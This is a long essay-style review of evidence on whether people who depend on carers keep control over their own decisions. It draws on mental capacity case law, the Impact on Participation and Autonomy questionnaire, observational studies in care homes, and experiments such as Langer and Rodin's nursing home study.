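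Moye (2015), in *Decision-Making Capacity in Long-Term Care Residents*, says that some disputes about capacity are really a "locking of horns" with the patient over control. Moye, a psychologist who works with older people, wants clinicians to support the patient before questioning her capacity, for example by speaking louder and more slowly, offering a hearing device, brightening the lights and asking whether she would like her family involved. A patient who heard only half of the explanation may give strange answers for reasons unrelated to her judgement.

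Some evidence of this pattern goes beyond single cases. Pratt, Jones and colleagues (1989) studied 64 elderly single mothers and the daughters who cared for them. The more personal care a mother needed, the less confidence both women had in her ability to make decisions. Some of the mothers may have had illnesses that affected both mind and body, which would make the lower confidence reasonable. But a mother who needs help with her buttons may also come to share other people's doubts about her and give up decisions she can still make.

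### Sound plans that come to nothing

Professionals can also make the opposite mistake, assuming that a person who explains a plan well will carry it out. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that adults can make their own decisions. A person lacks capacity for a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain makes her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. The test does not include the ability to carry out the decision, so judges and assessors have had to work out what to do about people who seem to lack "executive capacity", meaning that they describe a sensible plan but do not follow it.

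Hayden (2023) ruled on one such dispute in the Court of Protection case *Warrington Borough Council v Y (by her Litigation Friend, the Official Solicitor)*. Y was in her early twenties, and a motorbike accident had left her with a brain injury and no use of her left arm. David Todd, a neuropsychologist, found her articulate and funny but came to think her fluency hid her most disabling problems. She had difficulty showering, changing her clothes and cooking, and he thought she could not organise and plan or act on the motivation she expressed. He pointed to the "frontal lobe paradox", in which people with damage to the front of the brain do well in interviews and tests but badly in everyday life. Janet Grace, a neuropsychiatrist, thought Y's impulsive behaviour came from anxiety and autistic traits and had begun before the accident. Grace said that Y, like everyone else, was at risk of making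 harmful decisions when anxious or angry.

Hayden preferred Todd's opinion and concluded that Y lacked capacity to make decisions about her care and where she lived. But Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Executive capacity and the Court of Protection* reports that he held that executive dysfunction is not the same as failing the legal test, and that he took seriously Grace's warning that failing to act on what one knows is not automatically pathological. He thought that Y was making progress and that others had an obligation to support her so that she might make these decisions again.

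Y's two injuries call for different help. An assistant can fasten a jacket for a woman with one working arm without making any decisions for her. But suppose a woman with Y's planning difficulties says on Monday that she wants to shower every day, and by Thursday she has not showered. An assistant who starts the shower on Thursday is carrying out her Monday decision, but if she now says she would rather not, he is also choosing which of her wishes to act on.

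A diagnosis can also be given too much weight. In *CT (Capacity), Re*, Theis (2025) heard an appeal about a man in his fifties who had suffered a head injury as a child and had dysexecutive syndrome, the condition Todd saw in Y. CT had spent long periods living on the streets, and when he was medically fit to leave hospital he at first wanted to return to them. The evidence included nine assessments of his capacity. Doctors carried out five and concluded each time that he could not decide about his residence and care. An independent social worker and the local authority carried out three others and concluded that he could. In the ninth, a joint assessment, two doctors disagreed with a social work manager.

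The first judge found that CT lacked capacity, partly because CT could not weigh how his mental impairments affected his decisions. Theis allowed the appeal because this reasoning was circular. CT failed the test because he did not take account of his impairment, and the impairment then explained why he had failed. This approach would almost inevitably deny people with a mental impairment the right to decide. Theis also thought that the first judge had not properly considered the evidence of what CT understood about his failing body. When asked about returning to the streets, CT had said, "I can't do anything without help." But he was still refusing care for his incontinence, and this was damaging his skin. Theis sent the question of his capacity back to the first judge.

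By the end of the original hearing, both the local authority and the Official Solicitor, who represented CT, thought he could decide for himself. If they were correct, he had the right and the capacity to choose but very few options. The only alternative to the ward was the street, which he had by then ruled out. An earlier move to a care home had failed when he started a fire there the next day, which presumably made other places harder to find. He moved to a supported placement only in December 2024, about four months after the hearing.

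CT's wait is a reason to be careful with the practical advice on executive difficulties. Community Care's *Executive functioning and the Mental Capacity Act 2005* advises assessors that such difficulties are not in themselves evidence of incapacity, and to look at whether past behaviour demonstrates an inability to carry out stated intentions. *Executive function and mental capacity practice considerations* (2025) similarly treats repeated, apparently unwise decisions as possible evidence of executive dysfunction. It is sensible to look for repetition, since anybody can miss one shower, but a plan can also fail repeatedly because a helper did not come. If a man says he will eat properly and the assessor finds his fridge empty three weeks running, she should check who had agreed to do the shopping.

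### Help on the helper's terms

When the first judge considered CT's options, one relevant fact was that a care provider would probably forbid alcohol and illegal drugs. A provider may have good reasons for such a rule, but CT could not accept the help without the rule. Mrs White's aide had no power to impose a condition about the boxes, though an agency might.

Relatives' terms are harder to dismiss, because helping usually disrupts their lives. John Arras, an ethicist whom Maitland discusses, objected that patient-centred decision-making leaves out everyone else's interests, especially at discharge. He imagined an old woman who insists on going home and assumes that her daughter, a single mother with a full-time job, will come whenever she needs her. Arras asked whether the daughter's needs should not count as much as the mother's wishes, or even more. The mother's freedom to choose to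 live at home does not let her decide that her daughter will give up her job.

Blake Morgan's *AC and GC capacity hoarding best interests 2022 EWCOP 39* describes AC, a 92-year-old woman with dementia, whose son GC had moved back in with her about 11 years earlier and cared for her full time until she went into a care home. O'Brien's *Hoarding covert medication and capacity law* reports that GC hoarded, and that AC could not return home unless somebody first took away his belongings, which might have harmed his mental health. Because AC had dementia, the case concerned her best interests rather than her decisional autonomy. But she and GC would have faced the same obstacle if her mind had been clear.

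The ethicist Harry Moody proposed "negotiated consent" for conflicts of this sort. Everyone with a stake in the outcome gives their view and shares authority over the decision, so nobody, including the old person, can overrule the others. Maitland offers Mrs Moran's family meeting as an example. The proposal takes the daughter in Arras's case seriously, and it probably describes what many families already do. But it gives up much of the claim about assistance, because a woman who has one voice among seven does not have full decisional autonomy in the sense of having the last word about her own life.

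Some critics think that the process can be paternalistic or even coercive. A patient who wants to leave hospital by Thursday, and who needs the others at the meeting to help her up the stairs, is in a poor position to bargain. In her 1988 study of hospital discharge, Nancy Dubler gives patients some protection. She holds that staff must tell a capable patient what options are available, and that the patient has the right to take personal risks. Staff must also discuss the alternative that they think is best for her and that her family and community can realistically support. Maitland asks for less. She writes that the final decision is not the essential thing, as long as the old person takes part in planning it. On that view, the others at the meeting could listen to Mrs Moran and still send her to a nursing home.

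The daughter may refuse to visit every day, and her mother's autonomy is not a reason to force her. She has a weaker claim to decide whether her mother goes downstairs alone on days without a visit. She still has some claim, since she may be the one who has to leave work when the hospital rings. But if she makes her visits conditional on her mother staying upstairs, she is using her control over the help to decide what her mother does on her own.

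### How often this happens

Cases like these show that a failure is possible and how it happens, but they are a poor guide to how common it is. Collopy and Maitland wanted cases that illustrate a conflict, and CT and Y came before a judge because the professionals around them disagreed. There is little reason to write up a case in which someone asks to go home and does. The National Mental Capacity Forum (2026) collects case studies from everyday practice in Britain rather than from the courts, but still describes them as providing an "incomplete mosaic".

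The early surveys found fewer problems. Pratt and colleagues found that the mothers they studied were highly involved in decisions about their lives, from daily care to major health questions, though their daughters had particular influence over health, money and housing. Horowitz, Silverstone and Reinhardt (1991) found little evidence of significant conflict over autonomy between family carers and their frail relatives. The carers were more sensitive to the issue than the old people were. Both groups saw the disability as the main obstacle to autonomy, whereas disabled campaigners would have blamed the way others organise help.

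However, an old person's decisions may not take effect even when there is no conflict. If a researcher had visited the Morans a month after the family meeting, the children could truthfully have said that they and their mother agreed about the stairs.

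## Questionnaires and observation in care

Asking Mrs Moran how good her chances are of going downstairs when she wants to would reveal more than asking whether she agrees with her children. The Impact on Participation and Autonomy questionnaire (IPA), from Cardol's thesis, consists of questions like the first.

### The IPA

The English version of the IPA appears in *Permissions to Use the IPA* (2017), with a scoring key. The questionnaire takes about 20 minutes to fill in. Its 32 main questions mostly begin "My chances of", and each has five possible answers, from "very good" (0 points) to "very poor" (4 points), so a high score means little autonomy. The questions cover five domains: autonomy indoors, family role, autonomy outdoors, social life and relationships, and work and education. Respondents also rate how much of a problem any restriction is, since a person may have little say over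 the housework and not mind.

Before the self-care questions, respondents are asked to think about whether they can decide when and how things happen, "even when you are assisted by someone else". One household item concerns the chances of getting light tasks such as making tea done, "either by myself or by others, the way I want them done". A woman who cannot lift a kettle can tick "very good" if her assistant makes the tea as she likes it, while a woman whose family will not let her near the stove may have to tick "poor" even though she can lift a kettle.

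An independence scale would rank these two women in the opposite order. *Participation and autonomy, independence in activities of daily living* (Lili, Sunnerhagen and colleagues, 2024) used the IPA alongside one such scale, the Spinal Cord Independence Measure. A doctor interviews the patient about 19 aspects of daily functioning, and 100 points means full independence. Someone who needs an assistant to dress loses points, however closely the assistant follows instructions. If the woman with rheumatism replaced the agency worker who comes at half past seven with a personal assistant who came at five, her score on such a scale would stay the same, but her answer to the IPA question about getting up when she wants to could go from "poor" to "very good".

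Of the three meanings of "full decisional autonomy", the one the IPA comes closest to measuring is effective decision, at least as the person sees it. *Validity and reliability of the (adjusted) Impact on Participation and Autonomy questionnaire* (Berenschot and Grift, 2019) describes the items as emphasising decisional and not executional autonomy, and gives the example of a person's chances "to decide when I get washed and dressed". The English version instead concerns the chances of *getting* washed and dressed at the time one wants. A woman who decides each evening to get washed and dressed at eight the next morning, but whose worker always arrives at nine, might tick "good" for the first wording and "poor" for the second. The English wording is therefore the harder test of the claim about assistance.

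Some of the questions go well beyond control over tasks. Those on social life cover the respect a person receives and her chances of an intimate relationship, neither of which an assistant can arrange on instruction. The domains for indoor autonomy and family role are therefore more directly relevant to the claim than the others.

### Samples, reliability and change

*The development of a handicap assessment questionnaire* (Cardol, de Haan and colleagues, 1999) describes the first study of the Impact on Participation and Autonomy questionnaire (IPA), which included 100 outpatients, 30 of them with hand injuries. In *Psychometric properties of the impact on participation and autonomy questionnaire* (Cardol, de Haan and colleagues, 2001), 126 outpatients with neuromuscular disease, stroke, rheumatoid arthritis, fibromyalgia or spinal cord injury completed the IPA. Cronbach's alpha, which measures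 how closely answers within a domain are related (maximum 1), was between 0.81 and 0.91.

Seventy-five of these people answered again about two weeks later. Their domain scores were stable, with intraclass correlations of 0.83 to 0.91, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Single items were less stable, with agreement beyond chance ranging from 0.56 to 0.90, so one answer about dressing is a less reliable measure than the whole indoor score. According to Shirley Ryan AbilityLab, a rehabilitation hospital, 86 per cent of the people with neuromuscular disease responded but only 37 per cent of those with fibromyalgia. People too exhausted to complete a form may also have the least control over their day.

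A reliable questionnaire can still be poor at detecting change. *Responsiveness of the impact on participation and autonomy questionnaire* (Cardol, Beelen and colleagues, 2002) enrolled 57 people who were starting rehabilitation, 49 of whom completed the IPA twice, three months apart. The researchers calculated the standardised response mean, which is the average change divided by the spread of the individual changes, and compared the changes in score with the patients' own reports of whether they had improved. The scores separated improved from unimproved patients 50 per cent of the time in the weakest domain, no better than chance, and 92 per cent of the time in the strongest. The researchers wanted a larger sample to confirm the results.

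SCIRE Project (2020), which reviews research on spinal cord injury, lists the mean responses by domain. SCIRE Project's *Research Summary* (2024) adds the results of Noonan and colleagues, who studied 545 patients of a spine programme in Vancouver. The last column of the table gives the share of those patients who had the best possible score.

| Domain | Items in the English version | Alpha, 2001 | Response to change, 2002 | Best possible score, Vancouver |
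|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy indoors | 7 | 0.91 | 0.4 | 49.5% |
| Family role | 7 | 0.90 | 0.8 | 29.4% |
| Autonomy outdoors | 5 | 0.81 | 1.2 | 31.0% |
| Social life and relationships | 7 | 0.86 | 0.1 | 41.1% |
| Work and education | 6 | 0.91 | 1.3 | 38.2% |

Indoor autonomy, which covers washing, dressing, eating and going to bed, is the domain where the claim about assistance most needs testing, but it is also one of the two that responded least to change. This may not be a fault in the questionnaire, since the patients' routines may have changed little in three months. However, half of the Vancouver patients had no room to improve. The average indoor score was 0.55, and Noonan and colleagues could not distinguish a change smaller than 0.70 from measurement error, so a typical patient could not have improved detectably.

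The threshold would also miss an improvement for the woman with rheumatism. If her answer on getting up went from "poor" to "very good" with her new assistant and her other answers stayed the same, her indoor score, the average of seven answers, would fall by about 0.43. She would have regained two and a half hours every morning, but a researcher could not rule out that her score had changed by chance.

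The high scores in Vancouver are not good evidence for the claim either. Only 145 of the 545 patients had a spinal cord injury. The others had fractures or degenerative disease of the spine, and many of them may have needed no help at home. If a patient dresses herself, her rating of her control as "very good" gives no information about assistance.

Translation adds a further complication. In 2007 Kersten, Cardol and colleagues, in *Validity of the impact on participation and autonomy questionnaire*, pooled the answers of 53 Dutch and 53 British respondents. Only one indoor item, about washing and dressing the way one wishes, worked differently in the two countries. Dutch respondents gave it worse ratings than British respondents with the same overall indoor autonomy. The researchers treated it as two separate items, which is sensible for scoring but does not explain the difference.

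Berenschot and Grift had the largest sample, adapting the IPA questionnaire for 4,120 clients of Dutch social support, aged 18 to 103 and all living in the community. They chose it partly because it reflects how people live with the devices and assistance they have, so poor scores might indicate poor support. All five original domains remained, though the item on moving around indoors shifted to family role.

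Berenschot and Grift also suggest that municipalities could use such scores when they contract with care providers. Providers would then have an interest in the answers, and some providers' staff had helped clients with mild intellectual disabilities fill in the form. Berenschot and Grift told these helpers that the client's view should prevail, but acknowledge that the helpers' own views may have influenced the answers.

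### Control and physical independence

Lili and colleagues studied 25 Swedish adults who had lived with a spinal cord injury for an average of 17.5 years. Seventeen had help, nine from a relative, six from personal assistants and two from home care. The less independent people were in self-care, the worse they rated their indoor autonomy on the IPA (correlation 0.72), which suggests that needing help can affect a person's control over daily life.

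The result counts against the strong claim that a person's decisions take effect just as well when she depends on others, but it does not show that dependence itself causes the loss. Disabled campaigners would point out that people with the most severe injuries need the most help, and so suffer most when help is late or inflexible. Some respondents may also have rated what they could do themselves, despite the instruction to count help. The loss was also mostly moderate: 72 per cent reported some restriction indoors, but only 8 per cent, or two people, rated their indoor autonomy as poor or very poor.

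The link between self-care and family role was weaker (0.33) and could easily have arisen by chance. In the English version, from which the Swedish one derives, four of the seven family-role items include the words "by others", whereas the self-care section mentions help only in its introduction. People may rate control separately from ability when the question reminds them of their helpers. The difference could also come from the tasks themselves, since an assistant can make tea on request more easily than she can appear the moment somebody needs the toilet.

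But the British figures from Sibley and colleagues, reported by SCIRE Project, do not support this. Among 213 people, physical independence correlated at 0.68 with indoor autonomy and at 0.64 with family role. The sample included 60 general practice patients, many with only minor ailments, and such a wide range of health tends to make correlations larger. Even so, the gap in the Swedish study may well be due to chance, given its small sample.

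People's ratings of their autonomy also vary with abilities that are not mainly manual. *Time-Processing, Daily Time Management, and Autonomy in School-Age Children with ADHD* (Wennberg, Kjellberg and colleagues, 2026) compared 141 children aged 9 to 15, of whom a third had ADHD, a third had an intellectual disability and a third had neither. Occupational therapists tested skills such as judging how long an activity takes, telling the time and working out what would fit into a given period. The children's ratings of their own autonomy, on a different scale from the IPA, seemed to follow these results. Parents decide a good deal for any child of that age, so the finding does not carry over directly to adults in care, but it fits the argument that planning can be an obstacle of its own.

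### What residents say they want

People can have control over something and still prefer to leave it to somebody else. In *Autonomy, in Context*, Funk (2002) used interviews with 100 cognitively intact residents of six long-term care facilities in Victoria, British Columbia, to examine how much control they wanted. The interviewers described situations involving bedtimes, medication, a move to another room and advance directives (instructions about treatment in case a person later cannot decide). A large proportion of residents wanted full, independent involvement in these decisions.

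Residents with more education tended to want a more active part in decisions. So did those with more chronic conditions, which counts against the assumption that frail people would rather leave decisions to staff. The residents who wanted to be involved were also more confident that their views were worth hearing, but this is harder to interpret. Confident people may simply like deciding, or residents whose requests have not been acted on for years may lose both their confidence and their interest in being asked.

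Funk recognises that when patients have grown used to having no say, their stated preference for leaving decisions to others may only reflect what they expect. Urging reluctant residents to take part also carries a risk, which Funk links to Collopy, because a decision made under pressure from staff may not really be the resident's. Earlier studies had almost always found some people who preferred not to decide. Nine of 30 hospital patients in one study had no interest in taking part in decisions, and 38 per cent of the long-term care residents in another did not want to be involved in decisions about resuscitation. In a review by Benbassat and colleagues, the share of patients preferring a passive role ranged from 9 to 78 per cent. This wide range suggests that people's answers depend heavily on which decision researchers ask about and how they ask.

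*Autonomy, Power, and Decision-Making in Thirty-Six Retirement Communities* (Streib, 1985) covered communities in Arizona, California, Florida and New Jersey, where most residents let others make the decisions. The sociologist Gordon Streib called their autonomy latent because they wanted to be able to step in if a crisis arose or something threatened the community's stability.

The two findings are compatible. Streib studied how whole communities are run, and a resident may happily leave the budget to a committee but insist on deciding when to go to bed. Like the 93-year-old woman whose daughter picked her blouses, his residents had handed over decisions that they expected to be able to take back. They might not have been able to, since after ten years of leaving its affairs to a manager, a community may have nobody else who knows how the contracts work.

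Other residents never handed decisions over to staff. In *Unmet needs for proactive health services among older adults with functional impairment*, an interview study in Chinese long-term care facilities, a severely impaired resident said that staff left cold air on in the room all night, causing leg cramps and headaches. The resident had thought about dying. The interviewers classed this as a case of others misunderstanding or ignoring a resident's feelings. A general preference about decision-making would not explain it, because even someone who leaves the heating and cooling to staff expects not to be in pain.

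### What staff do

The psychologist Margret Baltes had observers record what nursing home residents did during everyday activities such as dressing, and how staff responded. Staff usually helped when a resident behaved dependently, and usually did not respond when a resident managed something alone. Baltes argued that residents' dependence was therefore partly a way of getting attention, and not just a result of frailty.

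The pattern concerns who does the task, but it can also affect decisions. If the resident had decided to put on the cardigan herself, an assistant who steps in has overruled her, however politely. The claim about assistance does not cover this loss, because it applies only to help that the person asked for.

Charles Lidz, Lynn Fischer and Robert Arnold also relied on observation for their 1992 book *The Erosion of Autonomy in Long-Term Care*. In their view, long-term care erodes autonomy, as the title says. Lidz and Arnold followed it with an article on the concept of autonomy, *Rethinking Autonomy in Long Term Care* (1993). The way care work is organised is part of the explanation. *Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings*, the plan for an intervention study, notes that work schedules can make staff less attentive to which activities residents would choose.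 A nurse who has to dress eight people before breakfast has reason to do up their buttons herself to save time, whatever she thinks of old people.

Nurses may also lack a clear idea of what supporting a decision involves. For Whitler (1996), in *Ethics of Assisted Autonomy in the Nursing Home*, 25 nurses in eight nursing homes in central Kentucky described how they might help residents preserve their autonomy. Whitler found seven kinds of help:

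- personalising;
- informing;
- persuading;
- shaping instrumental circumstances;
- considering;
- mentioning opportunities;
- assessing the causes of an impaired capacity to decide.

Most of the nurses recognised that autonomy was important but did not use these kinds of help consistently, and most did not adequately understand consent and capacity. Persuading fits awkwardly with the other kinds of help, because a nurse who talks a resident into a walk may be reminding her of something she enjoys or may just want her out of the room while somebody cleans it. Since Whitler interviewed the nurses, the study is better evidence of how they thought about their work than of what they did on the ward.

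The most detailed scenes come from Dutch group homes for people with intellectual disabilities, where a philosopher and an anthropologist shadowed care staff. *What is the problem of dependency?* (Van der Weele, Bredewold and colleagues, 2021) uses Eva Kittay's phrase "dependency work" for what staff do to make a resident's reliance on them more bearable. Much of this work is creating choices. A care worker, Jessica, offered a resident, Ireen, mushroom or tomato soup. There were sometimes more soups in the cupboard, but a longer list made Ireen anxious. An observer who heard only the question would have thought that Ireen had chosen freely from all the soups available.

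Staff also divided eating into steps. They handed a loaded fork to residents who could raise a fork but not load it, and put one prepared bite on a separate plate for residents who could pick it up themselves. This reverses the dressing case, since the resident does as much of the physical work as she can and the care worker decides the size of the next mouthful.

Some choices stayed with the staff because they controlled the supplies. Huub collected two cigarettes from the office every two hours, from a box his care workers filled. One of them, Erik, explained that Huub would never say he did not want 30 a day, but would not enjoy coughing and wheezing all day either. Erik may well have been right on both counts, but the staff weighed one against the other for Huub.

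Other workers found it harder to know when to stop. Ada wanted her new boyfriend to stay the night. Pauli, a care worker, hoped Ada would realise by herself that it was too soon, and planned to advise her to wait if she did not. Another resident wanted to quit her job, and her care worker Manuela had repeatedly advised against it. After a conversation about what it means to choose, the resident said that quitting was her choice but, having noticed that Manuela's opinion could decide the matter, added, "But you don't approve, right?" Manuela still disapproved but gave in.

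Van der Weele and colleagues conclude that such work ties residents more closely to the staff, who become indispensable to the choices they encourage. They also argue that dependence causes a loss of equality and a loss of self-worth, neither of which more control would solve. Staff sometimes let residents return a favour. After one worker had rubbed cream into Francien's hands, a colleague suggested that Francien do the same for the worker, and she did, smiling. The IPA has a related item, on which respondents rate their chances of talking to people close to them on equal terms, but it has no item about returning a favour to a paid helper.

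The scenes show what these staff did but not how often. The researchers observed from the staff's perspective and say residents may see other problems. Ireen and Ada live in these homes partly because they have difficulty choosing, so their cases are a poor guide to the woman with rheumatism, who would be annoyed to be told about only two of the five soups. The researchers still think their account applies to long-term care more widely.

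The closest recent work on residents with physical impairments is by van Loon and colleagues. *Developing a person-centred care environment* starts from the view that these residents can generally decide how they want to live, but that the conditions that brought them into the home often make it hard to carry out their decisions. Not everything the researchers saw fits this view. The woman who refused her Friday shower could carry out her decision by lying still, and the only obstacle was the nurse.

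### Where the two kinds of evidence disagree

The researchers who used the IPA did not observe the help their respondents received, and those who shadowed staff did not collect IPA scores. Their findings can still conflict. An observer would record that the woman with the new blouses chose none of them, yet she might well tick "very good" for her chances of dressing the way she wishes. She would be the better judge, since she had trusted her daughter to choose for her. *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care*, a review of 46 studies, concerns autonomy as residents perceive it, and an arrangement like hers would rightly count as a success.

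Observation is more useful than a questionnaire when a person has lowered her expectations. A resident may rate her chances of washing when she wants to as good because she now wants to wash when the nurse comes. An observer would see that the nurse never asks her, but can still miss that the resident once wanted something different if she gave that up before the observation began.

Staff accounts also need to be checked against observation. The group home workers mostly talked about dependence as the opposite of choice and control, and one described her job as finding a "golden mean" between control and dependency. Van der Weele and colleagues watched them work and saw a good deal of steering, as well as jokes and compliments that the workers had no professional terms for.

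Neither questionnaires nor observation shows much about causes. In the Swedish study, a severe injury might reduce a person's control directly or only because her help comes at fixed times, and the correlation would look the same either way. Baltes recorded the order of events, which is more informative, but staff may help the residents who wait because they have learned that those residents cannot manage alone. To find out whether a resident could still fasten her own buttons, staff would have to stop doing it for her for a while.

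Following the same people over time does not settle the question either. When 49 rehabilitation outpatients answered the IPA twice, their scores for getting out and about improved clearly in three months. Some were probably walking better, and others may have found a neighbour to drive them.

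## Controlled experiments on who decides and who does

Experiments are better suited than questionnaires or observation to finding out how help affects a person's control, because the researchers decide who gets which kind of help. If they decide at random, a later difference between the groups probably comes from the help.

A test of the claim about assistance would change who does a task while the same person keeps making the decisions about it. For example, if a nursing home resident has a geranium, either she or a staff member can decide when to water it, and either can do the watering, so there are four possible arrangements.

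| | The resident waters it | A nurse waters it |
|---|---|---|
| The resident decides when | She looks after her own plant | She gives an instruction and the nurse follows it |
| The staff decide when | She does a chore that the staff have set | The plant is part of the housekeeping |

According to the claim, a resident keeps control over her geranium if she tells a nurse to water it rather than watering it herself. The best-known nursing home experiment instead compared residents who looked after their own plants with residents whose plants the staff looked after as part of the housekeeping.

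### The plants and the death count

The psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin published their 1973 experiment in Hamden, Connecticut, as *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976). They suspected that many residents of institutions were in poor condition partly because they had almost no decisions to make, and that some of the damage might be reversible.

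According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)*, the researchers chose two floors of a residential home with similar residents and drew lots to assign the treatments. The home's administrator then held a meeting on each floor. She stressed the residents' responsibility for themselves on the fourth floor and the staff's responsibility for them on the second. Fourth-floor residents could make choices, such as where to meet their guests, and each had a plant to look after. On the second floor, the staff made the choices and watered the plants. Langer and Rodin found that the fourth-floor residents became more alert and active than the others and had a greater sense of well-being.

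The design's main weakness is that it randomly assigned two floors, rather than individual residents, to the conditions. If the fourth floor had a kinder head nurse, or the second floor had a run of colds that month, the residents would have differed regardless of what the administrator told them. The database also lists only 45 respondents and a non-response rate of 51 per cent.

Even if the treatment worked, the experiment does not show which part of it was responsible. The fourth floor got a speech that treated residents as capable adults, a set of decisions, and a plant to water. Langer and Rodin had no group that made the decisions but left the watering to the staff, so the effect of deciding can't be separated from the effect of doing. A resident who could no longer lift the watering can, but told a nurse what to do, would keep the benefit if it came from choosing and lose it if it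 came from watering.

Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 residents on the fourth floor (15 per cent) had died, compared with 13 of the 44 on the second floor (30 per cent). Rodin and Langer published this follow-up in 1977 with a z value of 3.14, which would make chance a very unlikely explanation, but a later erratum reduced the value to 1.74. Green (2014), a psychologist writing to a mailing list for psychology teachers, gives the corresponding p value as 0.0818. If the treatment had no effect on survival, a gap at least this large would occur about one time in twelve.

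Green saw no reason to be moralistic about the usual 0.05 threshold, but he doubted that the journal would have published the result with the corrected figure. His chi-square test on the raw counts gave 2.84, below the 3.84 that psychologists usually look for. He also calculated that the odds of dying were 2.4 times as high on the second floor. With so few deaths, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.85 to 6.7, so the data are consistent with a large benefit or a slight harm. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats the residents as independent, and people on the same floor share infections and staff.

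In the same exchange, the psychologist Stuart McKelvie defended the experiments after rereading both papers. He found no serious errors in the method and noted that the raters had not known which treatment a resident had received. He added that Rodin and Langer had themselves been surprised by the death rates and had admitted that they did not know everything about the patients. McKelvie still wanted someone to replicate the result. *Mindfulness* (2010), a Harvard Magazine profile of Langer, had reported that fewer of the fourth-floor residents had died but had left out the correction. It described the experiment as part of nearly every introductory psychology course in the United States.

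In any case, survival is an odd measure of control. The woman with rheumatism wants to choose her trousers whether or not it lengthens her life, and she would not have been satisfied with a long life on the agency's timetable.

In a later nursing home study, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, 14 residents received a message about control, choice and responsibility, along with real opportunities to exercise control. Another 14 heard about the home's commitment to caring for them. Based on the first group's reports, the researchers concluded that the treatment had changed what they intended. But with only 14 people in each group, only a very large effect would stand out from ordinary differences between residents, and the treatment again combined a message with choices.

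*A Quantitative Meta-Analysis and Qualitative Meta-Synthesis of Aged Care Residents' Experiences* pools a much larger body of research, with 30 reports, 19 of them quantitative, covering 2,668 people. Residents' wellness correlated at 0.33 with autonomy and at −0.16 with the experience of being controlled. These correlations support the idea that having control is good for residents, though feeling well may also make it easier for residents to insist on things. The meta-analysis relies on self-determination theory, in which autonomy means roughly that people act willingly and without pressure. This kind of autonomy does not depend on who does a task, since a resident can willingly let a nurse water her geranium.

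### Help with a jigsaw puzzle

In 1982 the physician Jerry Avorn and Langer published *Induced Disability in Nursing Home Patients*, a trial in which 72 residents worked on a simple jigsaw puzzle. They assigned residents to groups individually by lot, rather than by floor. One group got active help with the puzzle, another got only spoken encouragement, and a third had no practice sessions with the staff. On retesting, the helped group did worse than before and the encouraged group did better.

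This result fits Baltes's observations of staff who stepped in when residents behaved dependently, and the trial adds evidence about cause. But a jigsaw puzzle is an unusual task because almost all of the work is deciding where the pieces go, and a helper who places a piece has made that decision. The helped residents, who had not asked for help, therefore lost decisions as well as the handling of the pieces, so the trial doesn't show that people are harmed by losing only the physical part of a task.

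In a version closer to personal assistance, the resident would point to a piece and say where it belongs, and the helper would move it. She might then improve at solving puzzles as much as the encouraged residents did, though her fingers would get no practice. If she got worse anyway, that would be a serious problem for the claim about assistance, because a person's decisions might then deteriorate once she stopped carrying them out herself. The 1982 trial does not show which would happen. It also measured only puzzle performance after a short series of sessions, and did not test whether people get up when they want to.

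Many people drew the practical lesson that staff should help less. Vluggen, Metzelthin and colleagues (2023), in *EFFECTIVENESS OF THE “SELF-PROGRAM” IN DUTCH NURSING HOME CARE*, tested a training programme of seven sessions over three months in a trial that randomised groups rather than individuals. They observe that nursing staff often take over tasks and so deprive old people of abilities they still have, so the training is meant to get staff to encourage residents to do more themselves.

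Such a programme changes how much residents do for themselves, but it can also undermine their decisions. Ratzka's disabled colleagues who spent the whole morning dressing without help would have been ideal residents under it. If a woman asks a nurse to do up her cardigan because she wants to save her energy for a visitor, a newly trained nurse may encourage her to try the top button first. That would help her keep the use of her fingers, but it would overrule her decision about how to spend her energy.

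### A trial in nine Danish nursing homes

A Danish trial came closer to measuring autonomy itself, since its main outcome was how autonomous the residents felt. In *Perceived autonomy and activity choices among physically disabled older people*, Andresen, Runge and colleagues (2009) compared residents who received a programme of activities built around their own wishes with residents who received their usual care.

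According to the study's protocol, *Autonomy among physically frail older people in nursing home settings*, the researchers invited 105 nursing homes, of which 20 answered and 9 took part. The residents were at least 65, needed daily help with at least one basic activity such as eating or dressing, and scored at least 16 out of 30 on a short test of mental function. Within each home, the researchers assigned residents to groups by lot, drawing separately for men and women. The staff who normally ran physical training, social events or creative activities carried out the 12-week programme with their usual methods. Research assistants who did not know a resident's group read out six statements about self-determination in daily life, and the resident picked one of five responses to each.

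The 50 residents were in two groups, both of which began with average scores. After 12 weeks, both groups had high or nearly high scores, even though one had received only its usual care. After 24 weeks, both were back in the average range, though still above where they had started. Because the two groups' scores rose and fell together, this randomised trial provides little evidence that the intervention improved them.

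The scores of residents without a programme could have risen for several reasons. The researchers had expected some change, because frail people in institutions may get so little stimulation that being in a study is itself stimulating. Even a research assistant's questions about their possibilities for self-determination are unusual in their day. Both groups also lived in the same homes with the same staff, who may have begun asking everyone what they would like to do.

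The trial was also too small to find a modest effect. The researchers aimed for at least 60 residents in each group, the number they had calculated they needed for a related study in several Nordic countries. They ended up with 28 in the programme group and 22 in the control group.

Residents in the programme group were supposed to choose activities and then do them, so deciding and doing would again have changed together. But the researchers found no obvious match between residents' wishes and the contents of their programmes. A resident who asked to go out to the garden and got chair exercises had neither decided on her activity nor done the one she chose. Andresen and colleagues still saw potential for strengthening residents' sense of autonomy. The summary in *Older people's perceived autonomy in residential care* states more firmly that individualised support "can enable" older people's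 autonomy, though the control group's scores give little reason for that confidence.

The protocol endorses something close to the claim about assistance. It quotes Agich's view that relying on others does not threaten autonomy if it fits a person's sense of worth and identity, and it cites research in which people felt autonomous while depending on help. The trial assumed this and did not test it, since everyone in both groups needed daily help throughout.

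### Steering a robotic arm

Machines make it easier to hold a person's decision constant, because a researcher can switch the same machine between modes. *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim and colleagues, 2012) compared two ways for people with spinal cord injuries to control an assistive robotic arm. With manual control, the user steered the arm towards an object and made it grasp. With autonomous control, the user indicated the object and the arm fetched it. Autonomous control took much less effort, but users were more satisfied with manual control.

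This comparison comes close to testing the claim, because the user chose the object in both modes and the modes differed mainly in how much of the fetching she did. Users were more satisfied with manual control, which suggests that people can lose something they value when they let a machine carry out a task, even if it brings exactly what they asked for.

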